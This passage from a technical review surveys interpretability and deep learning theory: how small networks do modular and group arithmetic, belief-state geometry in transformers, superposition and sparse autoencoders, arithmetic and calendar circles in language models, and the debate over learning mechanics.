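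The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4. The numbers 7 and 9 add up to 16, which is also 4 on the clock, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All pairs with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network only has to recognise the line. ReLU neurons can do this with absolute values, without multiplying anything. The score at one frequency is

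$$\bigl|\cos\bigl(w_k(a-b)/2\bigr)\bigr|\,\cos\bigl(w_k(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is zero for opposite numbers such as 5 and 11, so the method fails for them. In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula 75%. Accuracy was also lowest where the pizza formula predicts it should be. With only one circle left in place, the network got 32.8% of pairs right and failed completely at certain differences between the inputs. Circles with different frequencies compensate for one another's failures, and accuracy rose to 91.4% with three circles and 100% with all six.

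As Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the strength of attention, networks switched quite abruptly from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks switched at higher strengths. Some networks near the switch may use both. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers the researchers trained arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did 6–12% of those with two to four layers. The cut-off for a clean circle was strict, so some of the rest may have had untidy circles. Others placed the numbers along a line or a looping curve, and the researchers did not explain the algorithms these networks used.

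Waves do turn up in very different architectures. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a model that generates images of the answers. Networks that learn clock arithmetic thus seem very likely to use waves, though not always in the same way.

### Matrices or cosets?

The numbers used in modular addition form a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 ways of reordering five cards also form a group, in which combining two reorderings means doing one after the other.

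Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. It uses representations in the mathematical sense, which have nothing to do with a layer's activations. Such a representation assigns a matrix $\rho(g)$ to each element $g$, so that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. The network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them and scores each answer $c$ by

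$$\mathrm{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1}),$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$. The score is highest when $c = ab$. On a clock the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the clock algorithm is a special case.

For reorderings of five cards, the formula with two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in one network's scores. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the test loss by 70%. The representations a network learned, and the order it learned them in, varied from run to run. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share general principles but not particular circuits.

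In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same architecture on the same task and reached a different conclusion. Each input's contribution to a neuron took only a few distinct values and was the same for every reordering in a coset, such as all those that move card 1 to position 5. Such neurons can signal that the combined reordering does not move card 1 to position 5. There are 25 possible pairings of a card with a position, and knowing which ones are ruled out identifies the reordering.

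Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a representation that uses a single number to record whether a reordering is odd or even. They also proved that counting shared cosets would produce the correlation with traces that Chughtai and colleagues had observed. When they reversed the sign of one input's contribution, accuracy fell to zero, but reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, which the coset explanation predicts and the matrix explanation doesn't.

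Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the two teams had each described part of the structure. The matrices of a representation can shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves, as rotating a tetrahedron shuffles its corners. The neurons are built from such sets, so each neuron belongs to a single representation, as one team had observed, and is constant on cosets, as the other had observed.

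This also explained why networks learn one representation by 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another of the same size. The common one has a set of five vectors, which requires 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs at least ten vectors and 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues also repeated the earlier interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, and the effects were in the same direction as before. Passing an intervention test is therefore weaker support for an explanation than it appears, although failing one can rule the explanation out.

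### Turning an explanation into a proof

A stricter test of an explanation is to use it to prove that the network's accuracy is at least some value. Running a small network on every input establishes its accuracy, but researchers who understand the network should be able to prove such a bound with far fewer calculations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that these proofs test both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

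Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks pay each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy whatever they attend to. The more of this explanation a proof used, the less work it took and the weaker its guarantee became:

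| Method of proof | Calculations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the network into separate paths and check simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention pattern to group small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the matrices on two of the paths | 2 million | 28.3% |

Most of this loss comes from small errors that the explanation doesn't cover. The table that sets the attention is a product of several weight matrices, and one pattern in it is about 620 times stronger than the next. Keeping only that pattern does little harm. But multiplying the matrices takes many calculations, so a shorter proof has to approximate each matrix separately and assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. If 100 errors of size 0.01 point in the same direction, they add up to 1, whereas errors in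 random directions typically add up to about 0.1. When Gross and colleagues approximated every matrix this way, the proof guaranteed nothing.

They suspect such errors often cancel for no reason that can be stated briefly, and suggest reasoning about the typical case instead of the worst case, which would give up the certainty of a proof. The problem is likely to be worse in deep networks, where errors pass through many layers.

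Wu and colleagues used the same method to compare explanations of the card-reordering networks. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. The coset explanation guaranteed 0% for all of them. For about half the networks, their own explanation also guaranteed nothing, and they identified ways in which many of these deviated from it. A failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, since researchers may have translated the explanation poorly into a proof, but here the failures revealed gaps that good agreement with the data had hidden.

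### Why training finds waves

A proof that a network adds with waves doesn't explain why gradient descent should arrive at waves. Part of the answer is that wave-based weights are easy to write down. In 2023 Gromov gave explicit weights for a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their sums. Let a neuron receive $\cos(wa+\varphi)$ from one input and $\cos(wb+\psi)$ from the other. Squaring the sum produces the product

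$$2\cos(wa+\varphi)\cos(wb+\psi) = \cos\bigl(w(a+b)+\varphi+\psi\bigr) + \cos\bigl(w(a-b)+\varphi-\psi\bigr).$$

Multiplying the neuron's output by $\cos(wc+\varphi+\psi)$ and averaging over many neurons with random shifts $\varphi$ and $\psi$ cancels every term except $\tfrac12\cos(w(a+b-c))$, the score that the algorithm needs.

The construction requires the output shift to equal the sum of the input shifts. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports the same relation in trained ReLU networks, even when so many training labels were wrong that the networks scored only 0.40%. Idealised networks built from the shifts in these failed networks scored 95.8%. Training had put much of the right structure in place, although the failed networks could not yet add and the researchers supplied the form of the idealised ones.

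Another approach is to find the weights with the largest margin, which is the lead of the right answer over the highest-scoring wrong one for weights of a given size. In the example with five numbers, a single wave has a lead of 0.69, while two waves at half strength have a lead of 1.25. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), Morwani and co-workers studied networks with one hidden layer of squaring neurons. According to Wu and colleagues, Morwani's team proved that the solution with the largest margin must have the structure that Chughtai and colleagues observed. This explains why training should end at that structure if it maximises the margin, but not how it gets there.

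More recent work studies the training itself. Kunin and co-workers showed in 2025 that squaring networks with small starting weights learn frequencies one at a time, strongest first, much as deep linear networks learn patterns. In 2026 Marchetti and co-workers extended this to other groups, with representations in place of frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) divides grokking into three stages, during which the penalty on large weights removes the unneeded frequencies.

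*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that analyses that begin by splitting the weights into waves assume part of what they should explain. The paper instead derives the choice of frequencies from the training data and the largest terms in the gradient. All these derivations concern networks with two layers of weights, which are simpler than a transformer with attention.

### Predicting the shape of beliefs

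With modular addition, researchers found the structure first and derived it later. But in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) first used a theory of optimal prediction to work out what a transformer's activations should look like, then trained transformers and checked.

Their training data come from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. One example emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, over and over. An observer who joins partway through doesn't know which of the three positions comes next, so the best starting belief is one third for each. If $\eta$ is the list of these probabilities and $T^{(x)}$ the table of chances of emitting token $x$ and moving from one state to another, the belief after seeing $x$ is

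$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. After a 0, the observer should expect the fixed 1 next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If a 1 follows, the observer knows that a random digit comes next.

At that point, 0 and 1 are equally likely, just as they were before the observer saw anything. The two beliefs give the same prediction for the next token but different ones for the token after that. A network that kept only its prediction for the next token would lose information it needs to predict later ones. The theory therefore predicts that activations contain the whole belief, although training only rewards predicting the next token.

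With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle. For a process called Mess3, the beliefs that can occur form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 and used linear regression to map its 64-dimensional activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations formed the same fractal. It emerged gradually during training and disappeared when they shuffled which belief was paired with which input, so the regression alone did not produce it.

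In Mess3, beliefs and next-token predictions determine each other, so the process can't be used to test which of them a network represents. The two can be told apart in another process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. For this process, the distances between activation patterns matched the distances between beliefs well ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match) and the distances between next-token predictions poorly ($R^2 = 0.31$). The beliefs were spread over several layers, and no single layer contained them all.

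The theory doesn't require a network to store beliefs in a form that linear regression can find. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit process without storing them that way. They also ran no interventions, so the activations might have contained beliefs that the networks never used.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, filled part of this gap. They gave six ordinary language models, with no further training, long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear regression on the activations recovered the beliefs with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers overwrote that part of the activations with a suitable belief, the models predicted about as well as before, but an unrelated belief made the predictions much worse.

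Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could already predict well. Even so, their main example, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted only about as accurately as a method that looks at the last three to five tokens. Its activations contained more information about the hidden state than it used in its predictions.

Natural text involves far more hidden states than a model has dimensions, so the model has no room for complete beliefs about them. If the world consists of separate parts, a network can save space by storing a belief about each part. Ten independent processes with three states each have 59,049 joint states, but two numbers per process, 20 in all, describe the beliefs completely. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reported that networks store beliefs about independent processes separately, and *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) found the same for two processes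 that influence each other, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992.

The match is much weaker when the process is hidden in natural-looking text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used eight hidden states and obtained an $R^2$ of 0.49 in the best layer. The beliefs read from that layer identified the current state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer.

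## Do large language models contain mathematical structure of the same kind?

Researchers understand what a language model does with ordinary text less completely than they understand clock addition in small networks. When they reverse engineer a language model, their working assumptions are that its activations break up into features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, and that small sets of connected components, called circuits, do the computing. They have found circles and waves much like those in the small networks, but it is often unclear whether the model uses them to calculate.

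### Features as directions

In many word representations, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Gender and royalty each seem to correspond to a direction in the vector space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that directions are a natural way for a neural network to represent features, because a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and can read off such a feature in one step. They found it harder to define a feature, and their working definition, which they admit is slightly circular, is a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron.

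Single neurons would be the easiest directions to study, but many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. Superposition, in which a model stores features in overlapping directions, could explain this. A space with $m$ dimensions can contain at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $m$.

Elhage and his co-authors demonstrated superposition in a small network that squeezes a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and tries to recover it:

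$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b), \qquad L = \sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x_i')^2.$$

$I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, and training minimises the average of $L$ over many inputs. Most features are zero in any one input.

Two features can share a single dimension if $h = x_1 - x_2$, with no bias. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, then $h = 1$ and the outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(1) = 1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$, which is correct. The outputs are also correct if only the second is active. The method fails only when both are active, because they cancel. If each is independently active 5% of the time, that happens for 0.25% of inputs, whereas a network that represented only the first feature would miss the second for 5% of inputs. Without the ReLU, each feature would produce a spurious negative output for the other, and superposition would never help.

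With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually active. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

In a larger experiment with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features sorted themselves into small groups with regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured the share of a dimension that each feature receives. If feature $i$ has the direction $W_i$, and $u_i$ is that direction scaled to length 1, its share is

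$$\frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j(u_i\cdot W_j)^2}.$$

The shares clustered at particular fractions:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel one another will settle on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the geometry was partly peculiar to their toy model. When they made one feature rarer than the rest, the pentagon bent and eventually broke into two opposite pairs, and in real text some features are far more common than others.

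### Sparse autoencoders

If a model stores its features in superposition, researchers have to disentangle them. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to describe each activation vector $a$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ea), \qquad \text{loss} = \|a - Vz\|^2 + \lambda\sum_k z_k.$$

The columns of $V$ are the directions, and the entries of $z$ give the strength of each one. The first term of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength, which pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. $z$ usually has many more entries than $a$.

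The pentagon shows why the penalty helps. An activation that points exactly along one feature could be described as that feature at strength 1, or as its two neighbours at strength 1.62 each. Both descriptions are exact, but the penalty is 1 for the first and 3.24 for the second. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no training objective of this type can reliably separate two features that always occur together.

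### Addition: a helix or a bag of tricks?

Arithmetic allows the closest comparison with the small networks. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion weights add two numbers below 100. They found that each model's activations for a number $a$ are close to a weighted combination of

$$a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10 \text{ and } 100.$$

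A helix combines a line with a circle, and this one has four circles. The circle with period 10 encodes a number's last digit, the one with period 2 encodes whether the number is even, and the one with period 100 encodes its rough size.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and replaced its activations for that number with the helix for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, while using the model's real activations for the right number raised it by 8.34. A statistical summary of the same size, based on the nine directions along which the activations vary most, raised it by 6.13.

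Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the calculation through the layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy both helices to the last token. Layers 14–18 combine them into the helix for the sum, and layers 19–27 turn that into an answer. This resembles the clock algorithm in small networks. But they could not isolate the step that produces the new helix, so it remains a hypothesis that the model uses trigonometric identities there. The helix was also a worse description than the statistical summary for some other tasks, such as integer division.

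Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had studied nearly the same models and reached a conclusion that sounds quite different. They located the arithmetic circuit by replacing one component's activations at a time with those from another arithmetic problem, and the resulting circuit accounted for 96% of performance. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer did most of the computation. Many of these implemented rules of thumb. One neuron, for example, was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each slightly raise the score of 158.

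An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to a rule of this type. Accuracy was initially 95%. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points on sums where the rule applied, and by less on others. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm.

The two accounts are closer than their titles suggest. In the clock formula, no single wave identifies the answer. For 36 + 47, the wave with period 10 peaks at every number ending in 3, and the wave with period 100 peaks near 83. A neuron that follows one of these waves looks like a rule of thumb when studied alone. Researchers still disagree about whether the rules fit together into a single scheme, and Nikankin and colleagues hold that the waves are only part of a messier mechanism.

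### Circles on the calendar

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) challenged the idea that every feature is a single direction. The researchers grouped similar directions in sparse autoencoders and found that the days of the week were arranged in order around a circle, as were the months. A circle needs two dimensions, and splitting it into two features would be misleading, because one coordinate gives a lot of information about the other.

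They then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". When they moved the activation for the day to another point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average, the answer changed accordingly. In the early layers this worked almost as well as replacing the whole layer's activation. The models appeared to be doing clock addition, on a clock of seven days or twelve months.

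Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found instead that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 to February. When they transplanted part of the activations from "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, the model answered February about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. Transplanting activations from a months question into a plain addition problem made the model answer 14, or oddly 114, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. For some months questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the activations still contained the correct sum, 30.

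The calculation does use waves, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 7 or 12. Just 28 neurons in one layer perform it for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition, with separate clusters for different periods. This supports the view that at least some of the rules of thumb belong to an orderly scheme. But Feucht and colleagues had to amplify the waves tenfold to steer the answers, so later layers may also rely on something else.

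None of this contradicts the intervention by Engels and colleagues. Moving a point on the circle changes which month it represents, so the answer should change whichever way the model does the sum. The intervention shows that the circle identifies the month, but not that the model adds by rotating around it.

It is also doubtful that the points between the days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the representation towards Sunday, as if the circle tracked time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift but found that it was at most about 6°, compared with 44–60° between neighbouring days. Phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. The researchers also gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation up to halfway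 to the next day. This changed the predicted time by at most about a minute, while an equally large push in another direction, off the circle, changed it by one to two hours.

When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation in an early layer steadily around the circle representing the days of the week, the output stayed nearly constant close to each day and changed quickly in between. They conclude that the circle consists of seven separate states arranged in a ring. Days of the week are discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently.

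### Where the shapes come from

GPT-2, a much weaker model, also arranges the days and months in circles, but it got only 8 of 49 arithmetic questions about weekdays right and 10 of 144 about months. If a model has the circle but can't do the arithmetic, the circle must come from something other than the ability to do it.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive it from how often words occur near each other. They start with simple word-embedding models, which learn only from these frequencies. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together and $P_i$ the probability of word $i$, such a model in effect builds the table

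$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

and uses its strongest eigenvectors as the coordinates of the words, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

Now suppose that how often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Each row of the table is then the previous row shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of any such table are sines and cosines. Four seasons are enough to show it. Let $M$ be 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones:

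| Eigenvector (spring, summer, autumn, winter) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.9 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.9 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.9 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.3 |

The top row is the same for every season. The next two rows place spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), in order around a circle. The last row adds a smaller, faster wave.

The same reasoning applies to sequences that don't wrap around, such as years of history. There the slow waves bend the line into a curve, and the faster ones add ripples. Each extra wave lets a linear readout locate the year more precisely. The predicted shapes closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a language model. The circle of months still appeared in the word embeddings after Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentioned two months, because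 many other words also vary with the season and together preserve it.

This is a derivation of structure in a network from structure in its data, which is rare for anything learned from natural text. It explains the shape of the representation but not what later layers do with it.

Language models appear to use this structure in some cases. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how a language model counts the characters in a line of text so that it can break the line in the right place. The model represents the counts along a rippled curve. According to Karkada and colleagues' summary of this line of work, models use such curves to compute increases and decreases.

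An exact formula for such a curve may hold only over a limited range. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that a helix explains 69% of the variance in one model's character-count activations for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when the range extends to 300. The model's typical line-breaking error was 7.3 characters after training to follow the ideal helix, compared with 4.6 after training directly on the task.

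### How many explanations fit?

A sparse autoencoder should find the same features every time if those features exist in the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The autoencoders had about 131,000 features each and shared only 30% of them. An older design with a penalty like the one above was more stable than the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the largest entries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that autoencoders can work well without finding reproducible features.

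Curved features may account for part of the disagreement, though nobody has shown that they explain most of the missing 70%. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an autoencoder can represent a curve with a few directions that span the space around it, or with many features that each cover a short stretch. Two autoencoders could both capture the same circle but divide it at different points and share no features. That would be a reason to compare groups of features instead of single ones.

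A worse problem is that features can look meaningful even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap and co-workers applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights, and the usual automatic interpretability scores did not distinguish them from trained ones. A random network still gives similar activations to similar inputs, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a particular word even if the network was never trained. A high score therefore shows that a feature matches something in the text, but researchers need interventions to show that the model uses it.

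Interventions can also support more than one explanation of the same behaviour. Suppose a network has to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. It could check that at least one is on and that both are not, or it could check for each of the two permitted combinations separately. A network with spare neurons might do both, and either circuit would then reproduce the behaviour when the rest of the network is removed. Méloux and co-workers showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that several circuits can explain one behaviour. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes the same difficulty in language models, where the circuit researchers find depends on how they do the analysis.

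Many of these studies use causal abstraction, a framework that *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out in general form. Under this framework, a network implements an algorithm if each variable in the algorithm can be mapped to part of the network's activations, so that changing that part has the same effect as changing the variable. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable assumptions any network implements any algorithm. Roughly, different inputs produce different activations, so a powerful enough map can recover the input and then run the algorithm itself.

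Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear maps. But that assumes features are linear, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Testing a map on something it wasn't fitted to partly addresses this. Feucht and colleagues fitted their waves on plain addition and then used them to steer answers about months and hours. If the structure came only from the map and not from the model, there would be no particular reason to expect the map to carry over to a new task.

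Finding the best circuit is also computationally hard. A model with 1,000 components has about $10^{301}$ possible subsets, and Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham showed in 2025 that many versions of the search are unlikely to have an efficient general algorithm. Such results concern the worst case, and the search may be much easier in a trained model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents an automated search with provable guarantees about the circuits it returns.

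### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

How much these problems matter depends on what interpretability is for. The ambitious aim is to recover the variables and steps that a model really uses. Engels and colleagues hope eventually to turn the circuits of capable models into formally verifiable programs, which requires the true variables. For them, two autoencoders that differ in 70% of their features are a serious setback, because at least one has missed a variable or divided it up wrongly.

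On the pragmatic view, a description only has to be good enough for a purpose, such as predicting or changing some behaviour, so two different descriptions can both be useful. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way of dividing up the activations, without claiming that the list is complete or unique. However, this view gives up on guarantees, since a description that has worked so far may leave out something that matters in a new case.

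Simon and colleagues compare interpretability to biology and their own learning mechanics to physics. Biologists learned a great deal about organs and cells without deriving them from physical laws, and by that standard finding the 28 addition neurons is a respectable discovery. The derivation of the calendar circles is closer to physics, but it does not explain those neurons.

### Do different models learn the same representations?

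If the structure comes from the data, different models should end up with similar representations. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes this similarity in how language models represent numbers. In 2024 Huh and co-workers proposed, far more generally, that as networks grow, their representations become more alike, even across different kinds of data such as images and text, and converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

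Whether this is true depends on how one measures similarity. One method lists each item's nearest neighbours in both networks and counts how many appear on both lists. Another, centred kernel alignment, compares the two networks' tables of similarities between every pair of items, but it has a bias that grows with network width. For 1,000 items represented by unrelated random vectors, the standard formula gives a score of about 0.09 at a width of 100 and 0.8 at a width of 4,000. Random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are all nearly perpendicular, so both tables look much the same. Larger models usually have wider layers, so their scores could rise even if they weren't converging.

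*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and co-workers, 2026) corrected for similarity that arises by chance. According to the summary in *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), the overlap between neighbours still grew with model size after the correction, but the growth in kernel alignment largely disappeared. As models get larger, they increasingly match in which things they place close together, but there is much less evidence that their overall arrangements match. Gröger and co-workers call this weaker claim the Aristotelian view. Shi and colleagues add that the original hypothesis asserts one of the strongest forms of similarity, but its main evidence is neighbour overlap, which is one of the weakest forms.

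The work on word frequencies suggests that some of this agreement arises because language models learn from similar text, which contains the same regularities. They should therefore arrange months and years in similar ways, even without a shared model of reality. Agreement between image and text models would need a further explanation, such as matching regularities in photographs.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity alone isn't enough to establish what a representation is about, and asks for an analysis of how models use the representation. For example, GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B both place the months on a circle, but Llama correctly answered 143 of 144 questions about the months, while GPT-2 correctly answered 10.

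## Is a general theory of deep learning possible?

Each theory so far covers a few kinds of network or a few measurable quantities. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that these theories are converging into one science, which they call learning mechanics. Critics doubt that it will explain much about the models people use, and some question why a trained network should have an explanation at all.

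### The case for learning mechanics

Mechanics works out how forces move objects. In training, the gradient plays the part of the force, and the weights are what moves. Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence for a mechanics of learning, each with a counterpart in physics:

| Evidence | Example in deep learning | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Some simplified networks have exact solutions | Deep linear networks | The hydrogen atom |
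| Infinitely large networks are easier to describe | The infinite-width limit | The ideal gas law |
| Overall quantities follow simple laws | Scaling laws, the edge of stability | Kepler's laws |
| Theory can separate the effects of hyperparameters | µP | The Reynolds number, which indicates whether a flow will be turbulent |
| Different systems behave alike | Similar representations in different models | Magnets and fluids near a critical point |

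Some theoretical results are simple enough to use as rules of thumb. If an engineer doubles both the batch size and the learning rate of stochastic gradient descent and halves the number of steps, the weights often follow nearly the same path. Theorists explain this by treating training as a random process in continuous time. The same approach predicts that for optimisers such as Adam, the learning rate should grow only with the square root of the batch size.

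Another regularity concerns the first layer's weights $W_1$. After training, they often satisfy, approximately,

$$W_1^{\top}W_1 \propto \mathbb E\bigl[\nabla_x f(x)\,\nabla_x f(x)^{\top}\bigr].$$

The left side shows the input directions that the first layer responds to most, and the right side shows the input directions that change the network's output most. The rule is inexact, but it often predicts the strongest directions very well. Theorists can only partly explain it.

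Diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures, can produce almost identical images from the same noise even when their architectures are quite different. The images must then depend mainly on something the models share, such as the training data, so a theory could leave out many details of the architecture.

These regularities show that there is something to explain, but not that one theory will explain all of it. The group is also not neutral, since part of the evidence comes from its own members Jacot, Cohen, Karkada, Atanasov and Ghosh.

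Learning mechanics would predict coarse quantities, such as test loss or sharpness, for typical networks. Classical learning theory sought worst-case guarantees, which turned out to be very loose. Predictions about typical behaviour can still be useful, just as engineers can rely on the pressure of a gas even though all its molecules could in principle move the same way at once. But such predictions give little assurance about rare failures, which is a problem because Simon and colleagues also want their theory to provide rigorous foundations for AI safety.

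In *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman (2026) calls mathematics critical to understanding a technology's foundations in a "precise, reproducible, and rigorous way". Much of learning mechanics meets only part of that standard; the central flow, for example, is precise and reproducible but not rigorous.

### Finite networks as approximations to infinite ones

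Much of this work assumes that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones. Simon and colleagues call this assumption the Discretization Hypothesis.

Compound interest works in a similar way. At 100% interest a year, one pound grows to £2 if the bank adds the interest once, £2.61 if it adds it monthly and £2.71 if it adds it daily. These amounts approach £2.718, the result of continuous growth, which follows a simple equation. On this view, adding neurons or layers to a network is like adding interest more often. The learning rate, batch size and dataset size may have similar limits.

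If the hypothesis is right, finite size generally makes a network worse, and its only advantage is that it saves data, time, memory and computation. A general benefit of finite size that nothing else could provide would refute the hypothesis.

Convolutional networks of ordinary width can beat their infinite-width kernels, but this doesn't show that finite width itself helps, because µP leads to a different infinite-width limit in which networks do learn features. Large steps steer training into flatter regions, but the central flow reproduces this effect in continuous time.

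In both cases theorists rescued the hypothesis by choosing a better limit. They may be right, but this approach makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because its defenders can always look for another limit. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet stated the hypothesis precisely.

The right limit may also involve several quantities at once. An infinitely wide network can fit any fixed dataset perfectly, so theorists can't use it to study how the loss depends on model size. To study scaling laws, they have to let the network and the dataset grow together, and the result can depend on the ratio between them. Language models learn from far more tokens than they have neurons in a layer, so a theory that takes width to infinity first may describe them badly.

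Superposition raises a different difficulty. Liu and co-workers argue that interference between overlapping features adds a loss that shrinks as the network widens, which would fit the hypothesis well. But an infinitely wide network might have room to keep its features apart, so the infinite-width limit could predict the loss correctly and still misdescribe how a real model stores information.

### What has theory done for large models?

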